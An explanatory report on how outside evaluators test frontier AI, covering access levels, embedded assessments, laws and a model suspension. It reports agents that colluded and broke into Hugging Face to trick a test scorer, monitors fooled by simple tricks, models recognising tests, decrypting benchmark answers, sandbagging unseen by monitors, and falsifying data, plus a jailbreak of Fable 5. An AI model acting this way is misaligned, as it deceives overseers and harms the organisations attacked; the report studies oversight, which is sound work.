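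"White-box" access lets researchers examine a model's weights, the calculations it makes while producing an answer, or both. "Grey-box" access is more limited. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders now need to see inside models because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that could deceive people and recognise tests might behave well in every test but differently in use. Its answers would not reveal the difference, but its internal activity might. Researchers cannot yet read that activity reliably, so white-box access gives them better, but not conclusive, evidence of how a model would behave in use.

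Training records help to explain how a behaviour arose. During one phase of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, according to figures that Charnock and colleagues cite. Someone testing only the finished model could measure the final rate but would not know that it had risen, or what the model was learning at the time. Charnock and colleagues also describe a more worrying possibility, which Apollo has raised. Signs of scheming (pretending to follow instructions while pursuing another aim) could increase during training, then disappear by the time of release because the model had learned to phrase its reasoning innocently.

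Giving outsiders access to earlier versions of a model need not be expensive. Developers can offer these versions through the same interface as the finished model, and outsiders can test them while training continues, so testing need not delay a release. Access to the tasks and scoring rules used in training is more commercially sensitive, but a random sample might be enough to show whether those tasks and rules reward cheating.

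Evaluators need access to a company to answer questions about its conduct. They can attack its live monitoring systems, read incident reports, and ask engineers where they think the gaps are. Each source helps check the others, since a written policy may differ from what staff do. Staff may also behave differently when an evaluator is present, or move awkward conversations to channels the evaluator can't see.

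Research that relies on the deepest access tends to be the hardest for others to verify. Anyone can repeat a study that only queries a released model, but hardly anyone can check a study of a company's live systems. Outsiders need both kinds of research, and the deeper kind should not replace the more open one.

### Why testing just before release can come too late

METR argued that a company can endanger the public just by having a powerful AI model or using it internally. Thieves might steal the model, employees might misuse it, or an AI agent might pursue a goal that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control. If evaluators receive only the finished model, shortly before release, any of these could already have happened. Testing at that stage makes sense for products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and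 toys, because they do the public little harm while they are still in the factory.

METR compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which have to take precautions long before anyone sells a product. METR still considered testing before release necessary, since such testing can prevent much of the harm that outside users might do. But it wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast what their next models would be able to do, and avoid building models that their safeguards could not handle. Theft is a particular problem because, although a company can end internal use of a model within hours, somebody can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

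METR had more direct evidence for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and unpublished information. METR judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

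In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible by the permitted method, which gave many agents a reason to cheat. The agents identified the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined in anyway.

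Pre-release testing could hardly have prevented this. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no release date would have triggered an outside evaluation. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did get an outside evaluation. METR published a summary of its pre-release findings on Sol on June 26, less than two weeks before the agents began exchanging messages. That evaluation may have done its intended job well, but it could not cover how copies of Sol would behave when OpenAI ran them alongside hundreds of other agents with some safeguards deliberately switched off.

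The incident also happened during a safety-relevant test. Testing a model that can hack is itself a risky form of internal use and needs its own safeguards, though people who want more testing before deployment usually think of a test as coming before the danger starts. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent activity, but its monitors of the agents' reasoning did not run on these tests. A company can report a reassuring overall figure even when the small part it leaves out is the most dangerous.

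Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) said better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. This should help, but the public would need someone outside the company to check whether it works.

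### The first assessments inside companies

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. METR carried out the first at a frontier AI company in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The system missed some kinds of activity completely, and simple tricks reliably fooled the monitors. Anthropic fixed one serious flaw within 24 hours of learning about it. METR called another "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a remote tester would probably have missed it.

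One person can test only a limited amount in three weeks. METR's account does not mention testing what happens after a monitor raises an alarm, such as whether a human reviews the alarm in time to prevent harm. Anthropic has acknowledged that it had not extensively evaluated that stage itself. The companies also change their systems constantly, so a finding from March may have been out of date by the summer.

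The second embedded assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, in July and August. OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps in the data, and they significantly revised and expanded their report each time. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the revisions suggest that a report written after the planned two days would have been considerably worse.

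An evaluator who sees only the records a company selects can't estimate what share of the relevant activity they cover, even if the company selects them honestly. At first the investigators had about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received nearly 1,200, based on a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. They could then estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

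Outsiders could not query the research model responsible for most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The outside researchers also had to request data from OpenAI rather than take it directly from its systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why, one of them at OpenAI's request. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. These excluded questions are probably the most important for predicting the next incident.

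In October, METR reported another exercise at OpenAI that was more like the one at Anthropic. One person from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents, and they found new vulnerabilities. Evaluators have now looked for weaknesses in monitoring with this kind of access twice, and they found some both times.

### Can evaluators be independent of a company that lets them in?

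METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, in line with its usual policy. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since an evaluator who needs a company's fees has a reason to please it. But METR accepted free computing power, and OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report apart from a description of its scope and terms. The investigators wrote that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for that, though they seem to have pushed for as much openness as they could get.

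In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the online forum LessWrong, a reader blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators, accusing the company of demanding very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that America's National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an air crash, and suggested making this compulsory if companies would not agree to it.

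Karpf is skeptical of this arrangement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will sooner or later apply for one. He thinks the result would most likely resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company it audited before Enron collapsed in a fraud scandal. He quotes another writer, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

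In the discussion of *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, another LessWrong post, one reader defends the revolving door because few people understand frontier AI, just as few understand finance, and regulators need people who do. The reader thinks a much better criticism is that evaluators may keep quiet for fear of losing access to models. That seems right. Banning everyone with past ties to the companies would exclude most of the people able to do the work, but making evaluators wait a year before joining a company they had assessed would remove much of the temptation to favor it. Fear of losing access is harder to remedy as long as companies grant access voluntarily, because an evaluator that loses it may have little left to evaluate.

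The record so far is somewhat reassuring. METR published unflattering findings about Anthropic in March, and Anthropic responded by offering much more access. OpenAI had METR and Redwood back within two months of their report on the Hugging Face attack. But both companies could fix the flaws quickly and take some credit for doing so. A finding that a company should not release its most valuable model would be a much harder test of its goodwill, and nobody asked the evaluators to judge that in any of these exercises. Readers also can't see what an evaluator chose to leave out.

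Evaluators like METR are independent in that they can reach and publish conclusions that a company dislikes, but unlike air-crash investigators, they can't insist on seeing anything. This limit matters a great deal when a company would prefer not to know about its flaws, though it may hardly matter when the company wants to fix them.

### Rules for embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with ongoing access, whether or not other companies did the same. Altman then committed OpenAI to giving evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. These were promises by chief executives, and most of the details that determine an assessment's quality were still undecided.

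Charnock and colleagues proposed a set of terms that month, including that evaluators stay at a company continuously, because its models and safeguards change too fast for occasional visits. Continuous presence also prevents a company from inviting evaluators only when it expects a good result. America's nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and bank examiners have a permanent presence at the largest banks. Permanent evaluators might grow too friendly with their hosts, so colleagues based elsewhere should review their findings from time to time.

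They recommend a detailed public report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely embarrass it. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any cuts affected their conclusions. The company would then publish which recommendations it accepted, with a timetable. At the current pace of AI development, a quarterly report could easily describe safeguards that the company had since changed, and serious findings would need to come out sooner.

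Evaluators who find something serious would take it to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and then to the board or another oversight body if the response was inadequate. Charnock and colleagues would eventually add a government body for the worst unresolved cases, but they acknowledge that this may be difficult to set up while the assessments are voluntary. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because without a government body or some legal backing for evaluators, a company that ignores them risks little more than bad publicity.

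OpenAI published its own principles on September 22. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing the risks of an activity adequately. Assessors would cover training and internal use as well as release, look at whether training methods reward deception, and test safeguards with grey-box access. OpenAI would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

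Most of this is sensible, and it goes well beyond testing a finished model. Researchers who find security flaws normally allow time for repairs before publishing, since early publication would help attackers. Waiting makes less sense when a finding gives attackers nothing to exploit, such as that a safety case rests on weak evidence. A fixed deadline would stop OpenAI from using repairs as an excuse for delay. Building the work around safety cases also gives the company considerable influence over the agenda, because it writes the claims that the assessors check. OpenAI says it wants assessors to identify risks it may have missed, and they would need enough spare time and access to look for them.

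*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, states the basic objection in its title. The Hugging Face investigation illustrates the problem. Wijk and colleagues had some 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and far too little time to read them. They left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had misled them deliberately. The investigators disclosed all this in their report. They lacked a reliable way to read the records, and more access would have given them even more to read.

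The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Similarly, an AI company could advertise that it passed an assessment of how it monitors its agents, even though nobody had examined how its chatbot affects teenagers.

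Evaluators inside companies are unlikely to fill that gap, because most of the evidence about such harms is outside the companies. The researchers best placed to study these harms work in universities, clinics and schools, and few will ever join OpenAI or Anthropic. They would probably gain more from affordable access to models, including versions without safeguards when the research requires it, and from a promise that companies will not revoke that access because of what they publish.

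## How much independent research happens before a release today?

The amount of independent research before a release depends mostly on what the developer allows. California, New York and Illinois make large developers publish information about the risks of a new model, but none requires an outsider to test it before release. The European Union comes closer to requiring this, through a code of practice that companies can choose whether to sign. The US government also tests models, but companies take part voluntarily and the government keeps the details secret.

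### Laws and voluntary schemes

| Scheme | Research it calls for | Who does it | Before release? | Who can block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, but tied to a law) | Tests for four kinds of serious risk | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Yes | Nobody in advance, though the European Commission has powers of recall |
| California's SB 53 | A summary of the developer's risk assessments | The developer, with outsiders optional | Yes | Nobody |
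| Illinois's SB 315 | A similar summary, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | The developer, and an independent auditor | The summary, by the day of release; the audit, no | Nobody |
| US voluntary tests | Tests of hacking ability | The federal government | Yes, if the company takes part | Nobody, under the scheme itself |
| White House Accord | Outside audits | Auditors hired by the companies | Its deadlines are not tied to releases | Nobody |

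The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Companies can meet these duties by following the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A company that doesn't sign the code has to show that it complies in some other way, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The code covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking and large-scale manipulation. For each of these, signatories promise to test a new model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. The evaluators should get the version with the fewest safeguards, relevant information about the model's training, and enough computing power to repeat their tests. The company may not store or analyse what the evaluators type without their permission, which matters because a company that knows the questions could train its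 next model to answer them well.

Evaluators should also get enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. It does not require this minimum, so a company that allowed ten days could argue that this was enough for a particular test.

A company can skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, although the company can disregard minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. This exception is reasonable for a cheaper version of an existing model but rather generous for a modest upgrade, since the company is the first to judge which gains are minor. The second exception, evidently written with a shortage of evaluators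 in mind, applies if the company has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

Signatories must send regulators a report on the model before releasing it, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. Nobody has to approve the report before the release. The Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalls, were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

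American state laws require less. Under SB 53, a developer must publish a report before release that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any third-party evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes the last item as the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)", so a company could comply by reporting that no outsider had looked at the model. A July 2025 draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits starting in 2030, a delay meant to give what the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The final law does not require these audits.

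Illinois requires audits under SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026. The first audits are due in 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes the act as the first state law of its kind. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, which is more like a financial audit than a test of a model. The developer writes its own safety framework and sets the thresholds for dangerous abilities, so an auditor could find that the developer had complied with a framework that was itself weak.

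The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets fairly strict rules for auditor independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and although the developer can pay the auditor, the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act. The Act also goes further on internal use than most of the debate about pre-release testing. Large developers must send a state agency summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months, but the public will not see them.

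One requirement in the Act resembles a licence. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, release or operate a frontier model in Illinois. But the statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact details, so a company could file it without having run any safety tests.

A developer that skips its audit or publishes a false report faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer counts as large under the law only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the first fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. A company choosing between a fine and delaying its best model by several weeks might well prefer the fine, although it would also have to consider the publicity.

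Both states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A model below that threshold is exempt from these duties however capable it is, and developers keep finding ways to make more capable models with the same amount of computing.

More audits may follow. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, describes a draft federal bill under which the government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study whether a similar system would work.

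### The federal schemes

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing. Companies would give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before release, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. That is 21 or 22 working days, very close to the EU's example. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, would run classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The order expressly does not authorise the government to require a licence or advance clearance, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

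The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. It covers the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). An official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or what it would measure (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September, the administration had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

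There are good reasons to keep some tests secret. The NSA presumably knows more about serious hacking than any nonprofit does, and a company can't easily train its model to pass a test it hasn't seen. But other researchers can't check classified tests or build on them, so although these tests are independent of the developer, they aren't public research. If the results were reassuring, the public would have to trust the government instead of the company.

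Companies made another set of voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with Trump on September 29. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before the standards they are supposed to apply are settled. That is a tolerable way to begin, as long as nobody treats hiring an auditor as evidence that a particular model is safe.

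### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

None of these schemes explicitly gives anyone the power to stop a release in advance, but in June 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models it had already released. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9. On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off every user, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back on July 1.

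The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The researchers had used a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on the evening of June 11 and the next morning. An Anthropic source said the government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat without giving further details.

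Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending their own software would ask.

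The administration saw it differently. One official said that Mythos had set a new bar, and that any model at that level would have to go through the administration. Another source said Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. On this view, the worry was that someone had got past the safeguards of an exceptionally capable hacking model at all. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that these particular results were not dangerous, but not that the same method would fail on something harder.

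Anthropic says that the method exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities, and that government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The suspension looks like an overreaction on the published evidence, but nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake. Even Moussouris got the Amazon report from Anthropic. Outsiders can't properly judge the decision without knowing the government's reasoning.

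A lack of testing before release doesn't explain the episode well. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

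Nobody had an agreed way to decide how serious a narrower jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would presumably score low on at least the first two. Such a scale would have been much more useful in May than in July. More days with one finished model would not have produced this kind of research.

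To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear what else the government had asked for when it partly cleared Mythos 5 in late June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026), but another company could not test its model against that standard.

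OpenAI also had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar abilities (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A person familiar with the Fable case called the result a "de-facto licensing regime". Ten days before the suspension, the president had disclaimed any power to create one. So in practice the government can stop a model, but companies don't know in advance what evidence would lead it to do so or to reverse its decision.

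### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing

Anthropic proposed a more formal version of this power in the same month. The framework it published with Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the US government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers would have to test their models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks and for the ability to automate AI research, then publish a summary. At least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. Fines would rise with repeated violations and depend on global revenue, which would make them a much stronger deterrent than those in Illinois.

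The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and Illinois, but only if the developer had more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. This would cover more efficient models while exempting university groups and most start-ups.

Anthropic requested a power that the government had just used against it, or was about to use, but its complaint about the suspension was largely that no clear rules or evidence supported it, and its proposal includes safeguards against misuse of the power. An obvious weakness of the proposal is that, in the published summary, the independent evaluator's main task is to review the developer's work. A good reviewer can notice a missing test or an unjustified conclusion, but may miss a danger that the developer's tests were never designed to find.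 The proposal would be stronger if evaluators had to run some tests of their own choosing, as is more or less expected under the EU's code.

### What testers get in practice

Before a model is released, an outside evaluator may get no access to it, less than a week, or more than 20 business days. METR had ten days with Mythos 5.1, which is in the middle of that range and half as long as the EU's example.

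The time testers get before a release seems to be shrinking for at least some groups. In late July 2026, testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). These are the recollections of an unstated number of people, so they can't show how far the average has fallen, and testers with complaints may be overrepresented. But the reports are more believable because testers need the companies' goodwill and have little to gain from complaining about them publicly.

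The number of days of access can also be misleading, because testers often share a usage limit that keeps them from finishing in time. Suppose five groups share a limit of 20,000 requests a day, and each needs 50,000 requests to run its tests. Each group gets 4,000 requests a day and needs twelve and a half days to finish, so with five days of access it completes only 40% of its tests. Raising the limit would use some of the company's computing power but wouldn't delay the release, so it is one of the easier improvements to make.

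Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that short windows, limited access and expensive tests all seem to result from access being voluntary. That is convincing for the first two, which a legal right to 20 days of access and a reasonable usage limit would largely solve. Such a right would do less to lower the price of the tests, which depends mostly on what a test has to contain.

Chris Canal's evaluation company, EquiStamp, has run into that problem. Someone asked it to build a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said that to do this responsibly, he would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the governments of Russia and North Korea. A benchmark with 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million before anyone ran a model on it, and each flaw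 would lose its value once published. One frontier company told Canal that its model could find new flaws on the open internet instead. That might be cheaper, but the attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to recommend.

### People, money and computing power

Public research on frontier models has much less funding than the companies that build them. METR raised $71 million in commitments over six months, or about $142 million a year if it kept raising money at that rate. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company could spend seven times that much a year on AI research and development and still be too small to regulate if its revenue were low enough.

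The difference in staff may matter more just before a release. In the month before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. An evaluator with a few dozen specialists has no other teams to draw on. METR and Redwood each sent one person to test OpenAI's internal monitoring in October.

Computing power is the scarcest of the three for university researchers. OpenAI gave the three Hugging Face investigators model time worth more than $20,000 per person per day. After the suspension, Anthropic promised to set aside a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research but gave no figure. Because the promise was made to the government, a university group studying, for example, how chatbots affect depressed teenagers would get nothing from it.

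Legislators have made allowances for the shortage of auditors. California's draft would have delayed compulsory audits until 2030, Illinois is delaying them until 2028, and the EU excuses companies that can't find an evaluator. These delays are understandable, since a rushed audit by unqualified people could be worse than none. But organisations usually hire and train people when they expect customers, so a firm date for compulsory audits probably does more to create auditors than an open-ended exemption.

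### Is the research falling behind?

METR's budget and the size of its teams show that public research is small, but not that it is falling behind. A few good people might be able to establish that a model can't do something, if the question is narrow and the answer is clear. If anything, recent evidence suggests the opposite of falling behind. METR has raised a lot of money recently, and in the past year evaluators have got much deeper access to companies, including the embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI.

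To show that research is falling behind, one has to compare its growth with the growth in what it has to study. If evaluators' capacity grows by 50% in a year but companies release twice as many models, each model gets 25% less attention on average.

Releases are frequent. Between June and November 2026, METR published pre-release findings on four Anthropic models and at least one from OpenAI. If each evaluation took the EU's 20 business days, one team working on one model at a time would have been busy for 100 of the roughly 130 working days in that period. METR can run several evaluations at once, and it evaluated Mythos 5.1 in only ten days. But the same experts also have to invent the harder tests that the next models will need, and they can't do that while they are evaluating a release.

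The shrinking testing windows that testers describe and the outdated benchmarks are more direct evidence of falling behind. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, had to develop its own test for its new security models because it had no better way to measure their abilities. Its chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking". If every model scores 95%, the test can't distinguish between them, and the companies may have trained on it. Rising test costs are also evidence, because an evaluator whose budget grows by 20% can do less than before if the price of a useful test doubles.

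Data on how models learn suggest that AI capabilities may be improving faster. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict text. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), using its own code as the unseen text. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

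This doesn't mean that AI is becoming dangerous seven times faster. The data come from one company and one phase of training, and nobody has a reliable formula for converting a fall in loss into, for example, skill at making weapons. The data also don't measure how fast evaluators are improving. In the illustrative model of the gap between capabilities and research, they are evidence only about c, the speed of capabilities, not about a or b. If c only doubled, from 10 to 20, while a stayed at 2 and b at 0.5, the gap would widen by 8 points a year instead of 3.

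Testing is probably falling behind for the strongest models, especially in hacking and long software tasks. The evidence is weaker for subjects such as persuasion or effects on mental health, where there may be little public research. A better answer would need a record of how many people tested each model, for how long and with what access. Some system cards and evaluators' reports already contain parts of this. When Illinois's law is fully in force in 2028, it will require large developers to produce a machine-readable summary of how much outside evaluators were involved in each new frontier model. If companies include the number of people and days, anyone will be able to plot the trend.

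## What can tests before release prove?

Even with all the time and access they wanted, testers would have to interpret their results. When a model does something dangerous in a test, the result is fairly easy to interpret, because the testers have seen that the model can do it. A test in which nothing goes wrong is harder to interpret. The model may be safe, but the testers may also have asked in the wrong way, tried too few times, or used a test that the model recognised as a test.

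### What success and failure show about ability

One success is usually enough to prove an ability. If a model writes a working attack on a piece of software, it can write such attacks, however often it failed first. The main complication is that a model can get the right answer without the skill the testers want to measure. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) gives an example from a benchmark that tests finding obscure facts on the web. The model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Doing that takes considerable ability, but it isn't evidence of skill at searching.

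A model's training data may also contain the answers to a test. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in September 2026, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra's training data might have included descriptions of those flaws, so OpenAI built another version of the test from flaws of the previous three months.

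Failing a test proves that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried thoroughly to elicit it, and small technical choices can change the score a lot. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the organisation ARC Prize, which scored Astra at 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and scored the same model at 99% with a new "harness", the software that connects a model to a test. Someone who had only the first harness might have concluded that Astra couldn't solve about a third of the test.

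A model that refuses a task can also be wrongly scored as unable to do it. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in its tests of dangerous biology, according to a system card passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra*, a LessWrong commentary. This overstates what the model can do, but that is the right way to err when the aim is to show that an ability is missing. Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 had a messier problem because Anthropic's own apps passed any flagged prompt to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and recorded the switch only in a separate log, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Testers who didn't search the logs would have reported a mix of the two models' results.

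A model could fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed Astra to sandbag, it could do so without alerting monitors built to catch it. Following such an instruction is very different from deciding to sandbag, but evaluators can no longer rule out that a model decided to sandbag based on a low score alone.

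Even a fair test can become outdated while the model stays the same. Mowshowitz quotes the results of a biology trial of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which expert teams used the model to plan difficult projects within 16 hours. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought the task would have been impossible in that time without the model. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the teams had significant trouble with the tools around the model. Someone could fix those tools a month after release, which would make the same model more useful. Mowshowitz doubts that trials like this would give warning before someone overcomes the models' weaknesses.

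For these reasons, evaluators tend to combine scores with other evidence. METR's hardest tasks could not establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. But METR also saw the model misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success, which supported its view that the model probably could not automate long research projects. In November, METR (2026) was "uncertain" about Mythos 5.2 but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Its observations dated from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release, and concerned an early snapshot. METR's conclusions about both models are informed and probably good judgements, but they fall well short of proof.

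### How many clean trials are enough?

Testers often want to know how frequently a model will do something it shouldn't, such as delete a user's files. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is high enough, that chance falls to 5%, and any model with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for a large n gives

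p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this 95% upper bound the "rule of three".

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

Three billion trials would take about 82 years at 100,000 a day. More computers would shorten this, but somebody would still have to devise three billion realistic situations and check what the model did in each. A billion uses is not many for deployed language models, which receive billions of queries a day according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025).

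The true rate may be far below the upper bound, or even zero. But small tests do miss real problems. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A test of 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of finding no falsified data.

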